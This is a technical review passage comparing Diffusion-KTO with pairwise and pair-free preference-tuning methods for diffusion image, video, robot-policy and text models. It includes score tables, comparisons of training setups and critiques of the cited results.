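Average scores from different papers aren't on a common scale, even for the same generator and prompts. For the untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts, Kang and colleagues report an average aesthetic score of 5.39 and an average ImageReward of −0.07, while Wu and colleagues report 5.93 and 0.18. The 0.54 gap in aesthetic score is more than twice Diffusion-KTO's largest lead over Diffusion-DPO on that score in either paper.

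The table therefore shows only the difference within each test, which is Diffusion-KTO's average minus Diffusion-DPO's. Positive numbers favour Diffusion-KTO. CLIP and HPS scores are multiplied by 100.

| Test and models | Prompts | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetics | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, SD 1.5, released models | Pick-a-Pic | +0.28 | +0.83 | +0.18 | +0.45 | +0.56 |
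| Same | PartiPrompts | +0.21 | +0.80 | +0.19 | +0.40 | +0.49 |
| Same | HPS v2 | +0.31 | +0.99 | +0.17 | +0.45 | +0.20 |
| Wu and colleagues, SD 1.5, released models | Pick-a-Pic | +0.17 | +0.66 | +0.24 | +0.34 | +0.11 |
| Same | HPS v2 | +0.21 | +0.82 | +0.18 | +0.35 | −0.05 |
| Kang and colleagues, SD 1.5, retrained models | Pick-a-Pic | −0.17 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.09 | −0.32 |
| Same | PartiPrompts | −0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 | +0.05 | −0.09 |
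| Same | HPS v2 | −0.17 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.39 |
| Wu and colleagues, SD 1.5, both methods started from an SFT model | Pick-a-Pic | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.38 |
| Same | HPS v2 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.38 |
| Saeidi and colleagues, SD 2.1 | Pick-a-Pic; HPS v2 for the HPS score | +0.05 | −0.30 (version 2.1) | – | −0.9 (rescaled) | −0.03 |

The groups also used different numbers of prompts and pictures. Kang and colleagues made five pictures per prompt for Pick-a-Pic and the HPS v2 prompts, but only one for PartiPrompts. They used 400 of the HPS v2 prompts, while Wu and colleagues used all 3,200. Saeidi and colleagues report 2,500 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2, although its test split has only 500. They also used a later version of the HPS scoring model and put ImageReward on a different scale, so their HPS and ImageReward entries show only which method scored higher.

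### The released models

In the original comparison on Pick-a-Pic prompts, Diffusion-KTO scored 0.33 higher than Diffusion-DPO on ImageReward and 0.12 higher on PickScore. Other groups downloaded the two finished models and scored them in two separate tests, and Diffusion-KTO led by at least as much in both.

Sampling error doesn't explain these results. Kang and colleagues give one-sigma error bars of 0.03 for PickScore and 0.02 for ImageReward on these prompts. The bars are about the size expected if all 2,500 pictures were independent. Each prompt supplies five pictures, so the bars are somewhat too small, but a lead of 0.45 on ImageReward is still far larger than the error.

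The outside tests also help settle the doubt about HPS v2 in the original comparison. The original paper reports an average HPS v2 score of 0.333 for the untuned generator on Pick-a-Pic prompts, while Kang and colleagues get 0.265 and Wu and colleagues get 0.269. Kang and colleagues also find that the released Diffusion-KTO model beats the untuned generator on HPS v2 85.8% of the time. The original paper reports 62.0%, which is much closer to the 59.8% that Kang and colleagues find for CLIP.

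This makes it more likely that the original "HPS v2" column contains a second CLIP score. If so, the original paper understated Diffusion-KTO's result. Its corrected table shows a tie with Diffusion-DPO on HPS v2, whereas both outside groups find a clear lead for Diffusion-KTO.

Both groups scored the same two downloaded models, so they confirmed only that this particular Diffusion-KTO model beats this particular Diffusion-DPO model, not that Diffusion-KTO would win again if someone trained both from scratch.

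*Diffusion-SDPO* reports that tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO tended to raise the denoising error on both the preferred and the rejected pictures. The gap still widened in the intended direction because the error rose faster on the rejected pictures. This could explain the weakness of the released Diffusion-DPO model. Diffusion-KTO is less prone to this problem because 80% of its training draws directly lower the error on a desirable picture. None of the outside comparisons tracked these errors for both methods, so the explanation remains untested.

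### What happens after retraining

Kang and colleagues also trained their own models with both methods, and Diffusion-KTO's advantage over Diffusion-DPO shrank. On all three prompt sets, Diffusion-KTO stayed ahead on HPS v2, aesthetics and ImageReward but fell behind on PickScore and CLIP. Averaged over the five scoring models, its win rate over the untuned generator was 9 to 10 percentage points higher than Diffusion-DPO's with the released models and 3 to 5 points higher with the retrained ones.

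Both retrained models contributed to the change. The retrained Diffusion-DPO model was better than the released one, while the retrained Diffusion-KTO model was worse, despite training for 50,000 iterations instead of the original 10,000. A reader who saw only the retrained models would underrate Diffusion-KTO.

The learning rate may be responsible. Kang and colleagues multiply a base rate of $10^{-8}$ by the batch size, which gives $8\times10^{-8}$ for Diffusion-KTO's batches of eight. The original paper lists a base rate of $10^{-7}$. If the original code also multiplies its base rate by the batch size, the retrained model's learning rate was a tenth of the original's.

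The two methods also used very different amounts of training data. Diffusion-KTO's 50,000 iterations amount to 400,000 pictures, while Diffusion-DPO's 1,000 iterations, with 2,048 pairs each, amount to about 4 million. These settings follow each method's usual recipe, but the comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

Wu and colleagues tried a different starting point. They used HPS v2 to score the training pictures in Pick-a-Pic, kept the 500 highest-scoring ones, and ran SFT on them. They then continued training that model with the official code for each method. The results on Pick-a-Pic prompts were:

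| Model | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetics | ImageReward | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD 1.5 | 20.68 | 26.88 | 5.93 | 0.18 | 33.69 |
| Released Diffusion-KTO | 21.17 | 27.88 | 6.20 | 0.67 | 34.38 |
| SFT on 500 pictures | 21.24 | 28.11 | 6.34 | 0.76 | 32.93 |
| The same, then Diffusion-KTO | 21.25 | 28.11 | 6.34 | 0.76 | 32.96 |
| The same, then Diffusion-DPO | 21.31 | 28.08 | 6.35 | 0.79 | 33.34 |

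Diffusion-KTO barely changed the SFT model's scores, while Diffusion-DPO slightly improved three of them. One explanation is that Diffusion-KTO mostly works by imitation, so it can't improve a model much after SFT on pictures that are better than most of its desirable set. But the training may also have hardly changed the model, perhaps because of a low learning rate or a fault in the setup. Wu and colleagues don't investigate this, so the result is weak evidence that Diffusion-DPO is the better method after SFT.

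The test by Saeidi and colleagues is the only one of the three to use Stable Diffusion 2.1, and its results are mixed. Diffusion-KTO scores slightly higher than Diffusion-DPO on PickScore but lower on HPS v2.1, ImageReward and CLIP. It also scores higher on GenEval (0.5008 against 0.4857), which tests whether a generator draws the requested objects in the right number, colours and positions.

GenEval is useful because it checks concrete facts about a picture without relying on a model of human taste. But a gap of 0.015 is small compared with other variation in the same paper. The team's own method scored 0.5208, 0.4900, 0.5036 and 0.5100 with a beta of 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000, respectively. The drop and partial recovery suggest a good deal of noise.

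Both methods also had little effect on PickScore. Diffusion-DPO raised the average by 0.06 over the untuned generator, and Diffusion-KTO by 0.11. The released models gained 0.43 and 0.71 in Kang and colleagues' tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Saeidi and colleagues don't describe how they trained Diffusion-KTO. They trained their other baselines on a sample of 20,000 Pick-a-Pic pairs, cut to about 17,000 by cleaning.

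This conflicts with the original paper's results on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Diffusion-KTO beat Diffusion-DPO about two-thirds of the time on both PickScore and ImageReward. The newer result isn't strong enough to overturn the older one, because Diffusion-DPO had so little training data and no details are given about Diffusion-KTO.

### How well SFT does with more training

The results for plain SFT weaken the case for Diffusion-KTO more than the results for Diffusion-DPO do. The table shows Kang and colleagues' measurements of win rates over untuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, averaged across five scoring models.

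| Model | Pick-a-Pic | PartiPrompts | HPS v2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released | 67.1% | 62.9% | 67.9% |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained | 69.4% | 64.9% | 70.5% |
| Diffusion-DPO, retrained with their changes | 78.8% | 78.2% | 78.1% |
| Diffusion-KTO, released | 76.5% | 72.7% | 77.2% |
| Diffusion-KTO, retrained | 74.2% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
| Diffusion-KTO, retrained with their changes | 75.3% | 70.3% | 75.4% |
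| SFT on preferred pictures | 76.8% | 72.3% | 77.7% |

SFT and the released Diffusion-KTO model are within about half a point of each other on every prompt set. SFT has a slightly higher aesthetic score, and the two are close on PickScore, HPS v2 and ImageReward. In the original comparison, Diffusion-KTO beat SFT 72.8% of the time on PickScore and 64.8% on ImageReward.

The amount of training probably explains some of this disagreement. Kang and colleagues used their standard batch size and number of iterations for every method except Diffusion-KTO. Their SFT model therefore seems to have been trained for 1,000 iterations of 2,048 images, or about 2 million draws, while the released Diffusion-KTO model was apparently trained on only 80,000. If the original team trained its own SFT model for a similarly short time, both results could be right. Diffusion-KTO would then learn more from each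 image, and SFT would catch up with more training. That would still be an advantage for Diffusion-KTO, but a smaller one than the original comparison implies.

Participants in the original human study also preferred Diffusion-KTO to SFT, by 72% to 28%. None of these three papers repeated that comparison with people. People may notice an improvement that the scoring models don't detect, or the SFT model in the original study may have been undertrained.

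Another test by Kang and colleagues suggests that Diffusion-KTO resembles imitation. They measured how often a tuned model gave the preferred picture the higher implicit reward in 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic's validation set. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

| Model | Preferred picture has the higher implicit reward |
|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released | 48.3% |
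| Diffusion-KTO, released | 50.7% |
| SFT | 50.7% |
| Diffusion-DPO with their changes | 60.1% |

The released Diffusion-KTO model is no better than chance at predicting which of two pictures a person would choose, and no better than SFT, which never trained on rejected pictures. Yet it generates much better pictures than the untuned generator, which suggests that it learned what preferred pictures look like in general but very little about which of two pictures a person would choose.

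The measurement may understate what the model learned, because the implicit reward at one denoising step is noisy and the team doesn't report how many steps it used for each pair. But the same test gave 60.1% for the modified Diffusion-DPO, so it can detect a difference.

That modified version also has a higher average win rate than the released Diffusion-KTO model on all three prompt sets, so the original Diffusion-DPO model seems to have done poorly partly because of how its developers trained it. With an updated reference model, a method that learns from pairs through a concave value function can do at least as well as a method that learns from single labels through an S-shaped one.

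### How convincing are the rivals' wins?

Diffusion-DRO beats the released Diffusion-KTO model on most scores. Wu and colleagues report that, on Pick-a-Pic prompts, it wins 74.2% of the time on PickScore, 69.0% on aesthetics and 66.6% on ImageReward. It wins only 42.2% of the time on CLIP, so Diffusion-KTO's pictures seem to match their prompts better.

This comparison is uneven because the Diffusion-DRO team used HPS v2, a scoring model, to choose the demonstrations, although the paper presents the method as free of any reward model. Diffusion-KTO had no access to the human choices that HPS v2 was trained on. The team did not use HPS v2 for grading, which removes the most direct form of circularity. However, PickScore and ImageReward also predict human preferences, and they may overrate the same pictures as HPS v2 for the same reasons.

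The SFT model trained on the 500 chosen pictures shows a sign of this. It scores much higher than the untuned generator on aesthetics and ImageReward, but lower on CLIP. Wu and colleagues think the CLIP score dropped because the tuned model drifted from the text encoder that Stable Diffusion shares with CLIP. A simpler explanation is that the pictures became prettier and followed the prompt less closely.

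The fairer comparison is with the Diffusion-KTO model that started from SFT, since it also benefited from the 500 chosen pictures. Diffusion-DRO beat it 56% to 71% of the time, depending on the score and prompts. Diffusion-DRO beat the SFT model alone almost equally often, as one would expect if Diffusion-KTO had barely changed the SFT model.

Wu and colleagues also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare pictures. Each of the three comparisons used 60 prompts from the HPS v2 collection, with 35 responses per prompt. Diffusion-DRO won a prompt if most responses favoured it.

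| Diffusion-DRO against | Prompts won | Win rate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned SD 1.5 | 45 of 60 | 75.0% | 64–86% |
| SFT, then Diffusion-KTO | 40 of 60 | 66.7% | 55–79% |
| SFT, then Diffusion-DPO | 34 of 60 | 56.7% | 44–69% |

Counting majorities exaggerates small preferences. If each person had a 55% chance of choosing Diffusion-DRO on every prompt, it would win a majority on about 72% of the prompts. So the study shows that people prefer Diffusion-DRO to the Diffusion-KTO model that started from SFT, though possibly only slightly.

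The last two rows are only weak evidence that people prefer Diffusion-DPO's pictures to Diffusion-KTO's, because the difference is about 1.1 standard errors and the team drew new prompts for each comparison. The study didn't compare the two methods directly, and it left out the released Diffusion-KTO model, which has a much better CLIP score than the version people saw.

DCPO scores higher than Diffusion-KTO on all five metrics that Saeidi and colleagues report. On GenEval, the difference between 0.5100 and 0.5008 is too small to mean much given the variation with beta. The gap on PickScore, 20.57 to 20.41, is larger than the differences among most of the baselines. Unlike Diffusion-KTO, DCPO also uses descriptions of every training picture, generated by a captioning model with 34 billion parameters.

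When the team replaced Diffusion-DPO's prompt with LLaVA's caption for the preferred picture, the GenEval score rose from 0.4857 to 0.4958, so better text helps even when the loss stays the same. Separate captions would suit Diffusion-KTO because it already treats each picture as its own example, but the paper doesn't include this combination.

### Stronger generators

Almost all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kang and colleagues also tuned the larger Stable Diffusion XL, but they left Diffusion-KTO out of those experiments. Saeidi and colleagues didn't test their method on Stable Diffusion XL. Jiang and colleagues used both generators and list Diffusion-KTO among their baselines, but they describe it as adding a "Kullback–Leibler trade-off" to Diffusion-DPO. They seem to mistake what the K in KTO stands for, and their description omits the change from pairs to single labels.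 Their side-by-side pictures from Stable Diffusion XL show several rival methods but not Diffusion-KTO.

The results for other methods suggest that Diffusion-KTO would improve a stronger generator less. In the tests by Kang and colleagues on Pick-a-Pic prompts, the untuned Stable Diffusion XL averages higher than every tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on all five scores. The released Diffusion-DPO model for Stable Diffusion XL beats its untuned generator only 50.9% of the time on aesthetics, compared with 67.0% for the Stable Diffusion 1.5 version. Training on Pick-a-Pic's pictures seems to do little for the larger generator's aesthetics. If Diffusion-KTO's gains come mainly from imitating those pictures, they should also be smaller on that generator.

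## Use on other generators, and rival methods that need no pairs

All the tests of Diffusion-KTO so far used still images from Stable Diffusion. Other researchers have tried versions of the loss on a video generator, robots that fold clothes, and diffusion language models.

### From noise errors to velocity errors

The video generator uses flow matching, so its network predicts a velocity instead of noise. In the simplest version, training mixes the clean picture and the noise along a straight line:

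$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad u=\epsilon-x_0$$

Here $t$ runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise), and $u$ is the velocity that the network $v_\theta$ should predict. The reward has the same form as before, with velocity errors in place of noise errors:

$$R=\beta\big(\|u-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2-\|u-v_\theta\|^2\big)$$

*Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the pairwise version of this loss, called FlowDPO. *Golden Anchor for Video Generation* (2026) uses the same difference of errors to tune an image generator whose pictures serve as starting points for videos.

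The change affects how much each step counts. A predicted velocity implies the noise prediction $x_t+(1-t)\,v_\theta$, so

$$\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\|^2=(1-t)^2\,\|u-v_\theta\|^2$$

For the same improvement in noise error, a reward based on velocity errors is 1.2 times as large as one based on noise errors at $t=0.1$ and 100 times as large at $t=0.9$. Kang and colleagues had found that rewards based on noise errors were small at the noisy steps, which set the layout of a picture. Velocity errors give those steps more weight, and a beta chosen for noise errors no longer suits the new rewards.

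### Portrait videos

*CogPortrait* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) animates a portrait photograph to match a speech recording and a sequence of facial keypoints, using a system built on the video generator Wan2.2. The system often failed on rare movements, such as raising one eyebrow or turning the head almost to profile, so the team added a final round of training with KTO.

The desirable clips were real recordings of four kinds of difficult movement, with 350 training clips of each kind. For the undesirable clips, the team ran the current model on the same inputs and kept the results that followed the keypoints badly or no longer looked like the same person, so the labels reflect accuracy rather than taste. Each failure has a matching real recording with the same inputs, so the team could also have used the data as pairs.

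The paper gives the loss only in terms of log ratios and doesn't show the velocity form. The printed formula doesn't change sign for undesirable clips, so it works only if their weight is negative. Training combined this loss with the ordinary flow-matching loss at equal weight. It took two GPU-days, after seven for the main training. The table shows the results on a set of difficult movements.

| Measure | Without KTO | With KTO |
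|---|---|---|
| Facial movements present (higher is better) | 0.847 | 0.912 |
| Timing of those movements (higher is better) | 0.724 | 0.824 |
| Error in eye position (lower is better) | 0.0377 | 0.0311 |
| Likeness to the person (higher is better) | 0.909 | 0.939 |

Every measure improved, including two scores for image quality. But the model without KTO had no extra training on these clips. Continuing ordinary training on the 1,400 real recordings might have improved it as much, and Feng and colleagues don't report that comparison. All the good clips were also real and all the bad ones were generated, so the model may have learned to make clips that look more like real footage in general.

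The ordinary loss may itself have been important. Han and colleagues argue that subtracting the error on rejected samples pushes a flow model away from realistic output. FlowDPO scored 0.629 on their toy problem. Adding plain training on the preferred samples raised the score to 0.857, close to the 0.899 of their more elaborate method. An undesirable label in KTO has the same kind of effect as a rejected sample in FlowDPO.

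### Folding clothes

A robot policy can also be a diffusion model that generates a sequence of arm movements from camera images instead of a prompt. *Preference Aligned Visuomotor Diffusion Policies for Deformable Object Manipulation* (Moletta, Welle and Kragic, 2026) compares Diffusion-KTO with pairwise methods on such policies.

The researchers defined three ways of folding each of trousers, sleeves and T-shirts, which makes nine tasks. For each task, they trained a reference policy on 100 demonstrations of one way of folding, then tuned it with 60 winning demonstrations of a second way and 60 losing demonstrations of the third. The baseline only imitated the winning demonstrations, so it corresponds to SFT.

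The robot attempted each task ten times with each policy and earned points for every correct pick and place, up to a total of 1. The figures are average scores, not success rates. The averages over tasks below are calculated from the published results.

| Method | Trousers | Sleeves | T-shirt | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
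| Diffusion-RPO | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Diffusion-KTO | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Diffusion-RKO | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Diffusion-RPO compares each winner with every loser in the batch and gives more weight to losers whose camera images look similar. Diffusion-RKO, the team's own method, adds this kind of weighting to Diffusion-KTO.

Diffusion-KTO scored higher than Diffusion-DPO on seven of the nine tasks. Its overall lead of 0.11 is about 2.4 standard errors, judging by the variation between runs. Diffusion-KTO beat imitation on eight tasks, by 0.10 overall, or about two standard errors. Diffusion-RKO's lead over Diffusion-KTO is well within the noise. Diffusion-DPO scored below the baseline on four tasks, although the paper says that preference methods consistently beat the baseline across all tasks.

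The labels here are clean, because the team knew which way of folding each demonstration showed. Diffusion-KTO therefore can't have beaten Diffusion-DPO by discounting wrong labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues had predicted that DPO would do better on data with little noise, but the result fits better with the idea that Diffusion-KTO works largely by imitation.

Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because Diffusion-KTO also beat the baseline that used only imitation. Part of that lead may come from a better starting point. The baseline started from a policy for a separate folding task, while Diffusion-KTO started from one that could already fold the same garment in another way. Moletta and colleagues report that pretraining made no significant difference to the baseline.

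The training data also differed between methods. All policies shared 40 of the 60 winning demonstrations, but the team collected the other 20 separately for each policy by letting it run and having a person take over.

The method's printed loss has two errors, so anyone reusing the method should not copy it as written. The formula for Diffusion-KTO subtracts the reference model's error from the tuned model's, so training would reward a policy for getting worse at the winning demonstrations. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) correctly puts a minus sign in front of the same difference in Diffusion-DPO's implicit reward. The robots did learn the winning behaviour, so the sign error is probably only in the printed formula. The formula also leaves the reference point outside the bracket that the label multiplies, which shifts the curve the wrong way for losing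 demonstrations.

### Language models that write by diffusion

Some language models fill in masked text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. Like image generators, they can't readily compute the probability of a finished output. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that probability with an estimated lower bound and applies KTO to the result. On two datasets, an automatic judge preferred the tuned version of the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA to the original 65.9% and 62.3% of the time.

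Jindal and colleagues estimate the reward for the whole text, averaging over sampled steps, before applying the logistic curve, whereas Diffusion-KTO applies the curve to each step separately. They prove that random error in the estimate biases the loss, because the curve isn't straight, and that the upper bound on this bias shrinks as the estimate becomes less noisy. This approach should also work for images, but it would need more passes through the network for each picture.

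They also varied the ratio of good to bad examples and found that the model benefited more from the good ones. This agrees with the gamma of 0.8 in Diffusion-KTO and is again the opposite of loss aversion.

### Negative-aware fine-tuning

A method can learn from unpaired good and bad pictures without prospect theory. The most developed example is negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT). According to *π-StepNFT* (2026), NFT began in mathematical reasoning, where a program marks each of a language model's answers right or wrong. *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to image generators that use flow matching.

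Diffusion-KTO learns from a fixed collection of pictures, whereas DiffusionNFT generates its own throughout training. Each round works as follows:

1. A slowly changing copy of the model, here called the sampling model, generates 24 pictures for each of 48 prompts.
2. One or more automatic scores rate every picture. The program subtracts the average for that prompt, rescales the result and clips it to between −1 and 1. Call this number $s$.
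3. The program converts $s$ to $r=(1+s)/2$, which it treats as the probability that the picture is good.
4. It adds noise to each picture and updates the tuned model with the loss below.
5. It moves the sampling model a little towards the tuned model.

The loss has a setting for the strength of the update. With that setting at 1, one of the two values the team used, the loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[r\,\|v_\theta-u\|^2+(1-r)\,\|(2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta)-u\|^2\Big]$$

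where $v_{\text{old}}$ is the sampling model's prediction. The first term is ordinary training on good pictures. In the second, $2v_{\text{old}}-v_\theta$ is the mirror image of the tuned model's prediction, on the opposite side of the old one. Training the mirror image to fit a bad picture moves the tuned model away from that picture.

Expanding the squares shows more plainly what the loss does. Apart from terms that don't depend on the tuned model, it equals

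$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|(v_\theta-v_{\text{old}})-s\,(u-v_{\text{old}})\big\|^2$$

Suppose the old model predicts a velocity of 1.0 in one coordinate, and the picture's velocity there is 1.4. The tuned model's target is then 1.4 if the picture is as good as possible, 1.0 if it is average, and 0.6 if it is the worst.

At the start of training, DiffusionNFT gives the same kind of update as Diffusion-KTO, with SFT on good pictures and the reverse of SFT on bad ones. Diffusion-KTO's logistic curve weakens the push on an undesirable picture but never reverses it, so the denoising error can keep growing. DiffusionNFT instead gives every picture a target and pulls the model back if it overshoots.

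DiffusionNFT also doesn't need a picture's probability or a bound on it. Zheng and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, the loss moves the old model's prediction toward the good pictures.

The method uses the prompt's average score as a reference point, though it has no value function. Subtracting that average from a picture's score gives a gain or a loss relative to the generator's usual output. This reference point is arguably closer to prospect theory than KTO's, which measures how far the model has changed rather than how good a picture is.

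### Results of DiffusionNFT

The team tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a generator with 2.5 billion parameters, on five scores at once: GenEval, PickScore, CLIP, HPS v2.1 and a test of whether the generator can write legible text. The team did not train the generator on Aesthetics or ImageReward. The comparison includes FlowGRPO, a version of GRPO for flow-matching models, trained on one score at a time.

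| Model | GenEval | Text in pictures | PickScore | Aesthetics | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, without guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 | 5.13 | −0.58 |
| Untuned, with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 | 5.36 | 0.85 |
| FlowGRPO, trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 | 5.32 | 1.06 |
| FlowGRPO, trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 | 5.90 | 1.29 |
| DiffusionNFT, without guidance | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 | 6.01 | 1.49 |

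In a separate run trained only on GenEval, DiffusionNFT reached 0.98 in about 1,000 iterations. The paper's headline figure is an improvement from 0.24, the generator's score without guidance. The generator is normally used with guidance, so its score of 0.63 with guidance is the fairer starting point. In four tests with a single score, DiffusionNFT trained 3 to 25 times faster than FlowGRPO.

The gains on PickScore mainly show that training raised a score it was meant to raise. The rise in ImageReward from 0.85 to 1.49 is better evidence, but ImageReward is also an automatic score.

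Removing the loss on bad pictures made the scores collapse almost at once. Bad pictures seem to matter much less in Diffusion-KTO, which worked best when 80% of the images were desirable, perhaps because it can imitate stronger generators. A model that imitates only the best of its own pictures has nothing better to copy and may gradually lose variety.

Training was also sensitive to how quickly the sampling model followed the tuned one. Copying the tuned model after every round gave fast early progress and then instability, while very slow updates took too long. The team settled on updating the sampling model quickly at first and more slowly later. Other groups have since applied the objective to image editing (*MotionEdit*, 2025) and robot control (*π-StepNFT*).

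Other pair-free methods treat bad pictures differently. In reward-weighted regression, a low score reduces a picture's weight in ordinary training but never pushes the model away from it. The only outside pictures Diffusion-DRO uses are good ones. Zheng and colleagues describe DDO as an earlier alternative. It uses a high-quality dataset as the good examples and the model's own output as the bad ones, much as Feng and colleagues did for their portrait videos.

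### Choosing between them

No published study seems to test Diffusion-KTO and DiffusionNFT against each other, and their separate results aren't comparable. In the original comparison, Diffusion-KTO raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's average ImageReward by 0.52. DiffusionNFT raised a much stronger generator's average by 0.64, but on different prompts and with training that targeted related scores.

| | Diffusion-KTO | DiffusionNFT |
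|---|---|---|
| Source of pictures | Fixed dataset, mostly from other generators | The model itself, during training |
| Source of labels | Recorded human choices | Automatic scores |
| Pictures used in the main run | About 80,000 | About 2 million |
| Network passes to generate them | None | About 78 million |

The figures for DiffusionNFT rest on the assumption that each of its 1,700 iterations uses one full round of 1,152 pictures, with 40 denoising steps per picture. Diffusion-KTO needs far less computation, only about 160,000 forward passes in total through a smaller network, so it better suits a developer with little computing power and a stock of rated pictures.

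DiffusionNFT needs no collection of rated pictures, but it needs a score that it can compute for any new picture. A program can check an object count or a line of text automatically. To judge taste, the method relies on models such as PickScore, which was trained on pairs, so it still depends on pairs indirectly. In principle, a thumbs-up could set $r$ to 1 and a thumbs-down to 0, but people would have to judge more than a thousand new pictures in every round.

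A fair test of the two losses would use the same pictures for both. Researchers could use DiffusionNFT to generate and score a batch, mark every picture that scores above its prompt's average as desirable and the rest as undesirable, and train one copy of the generator with each loss. This would show whether the generator learns more from undesirable pictures with the logistic curve or with the mirrored prediction.
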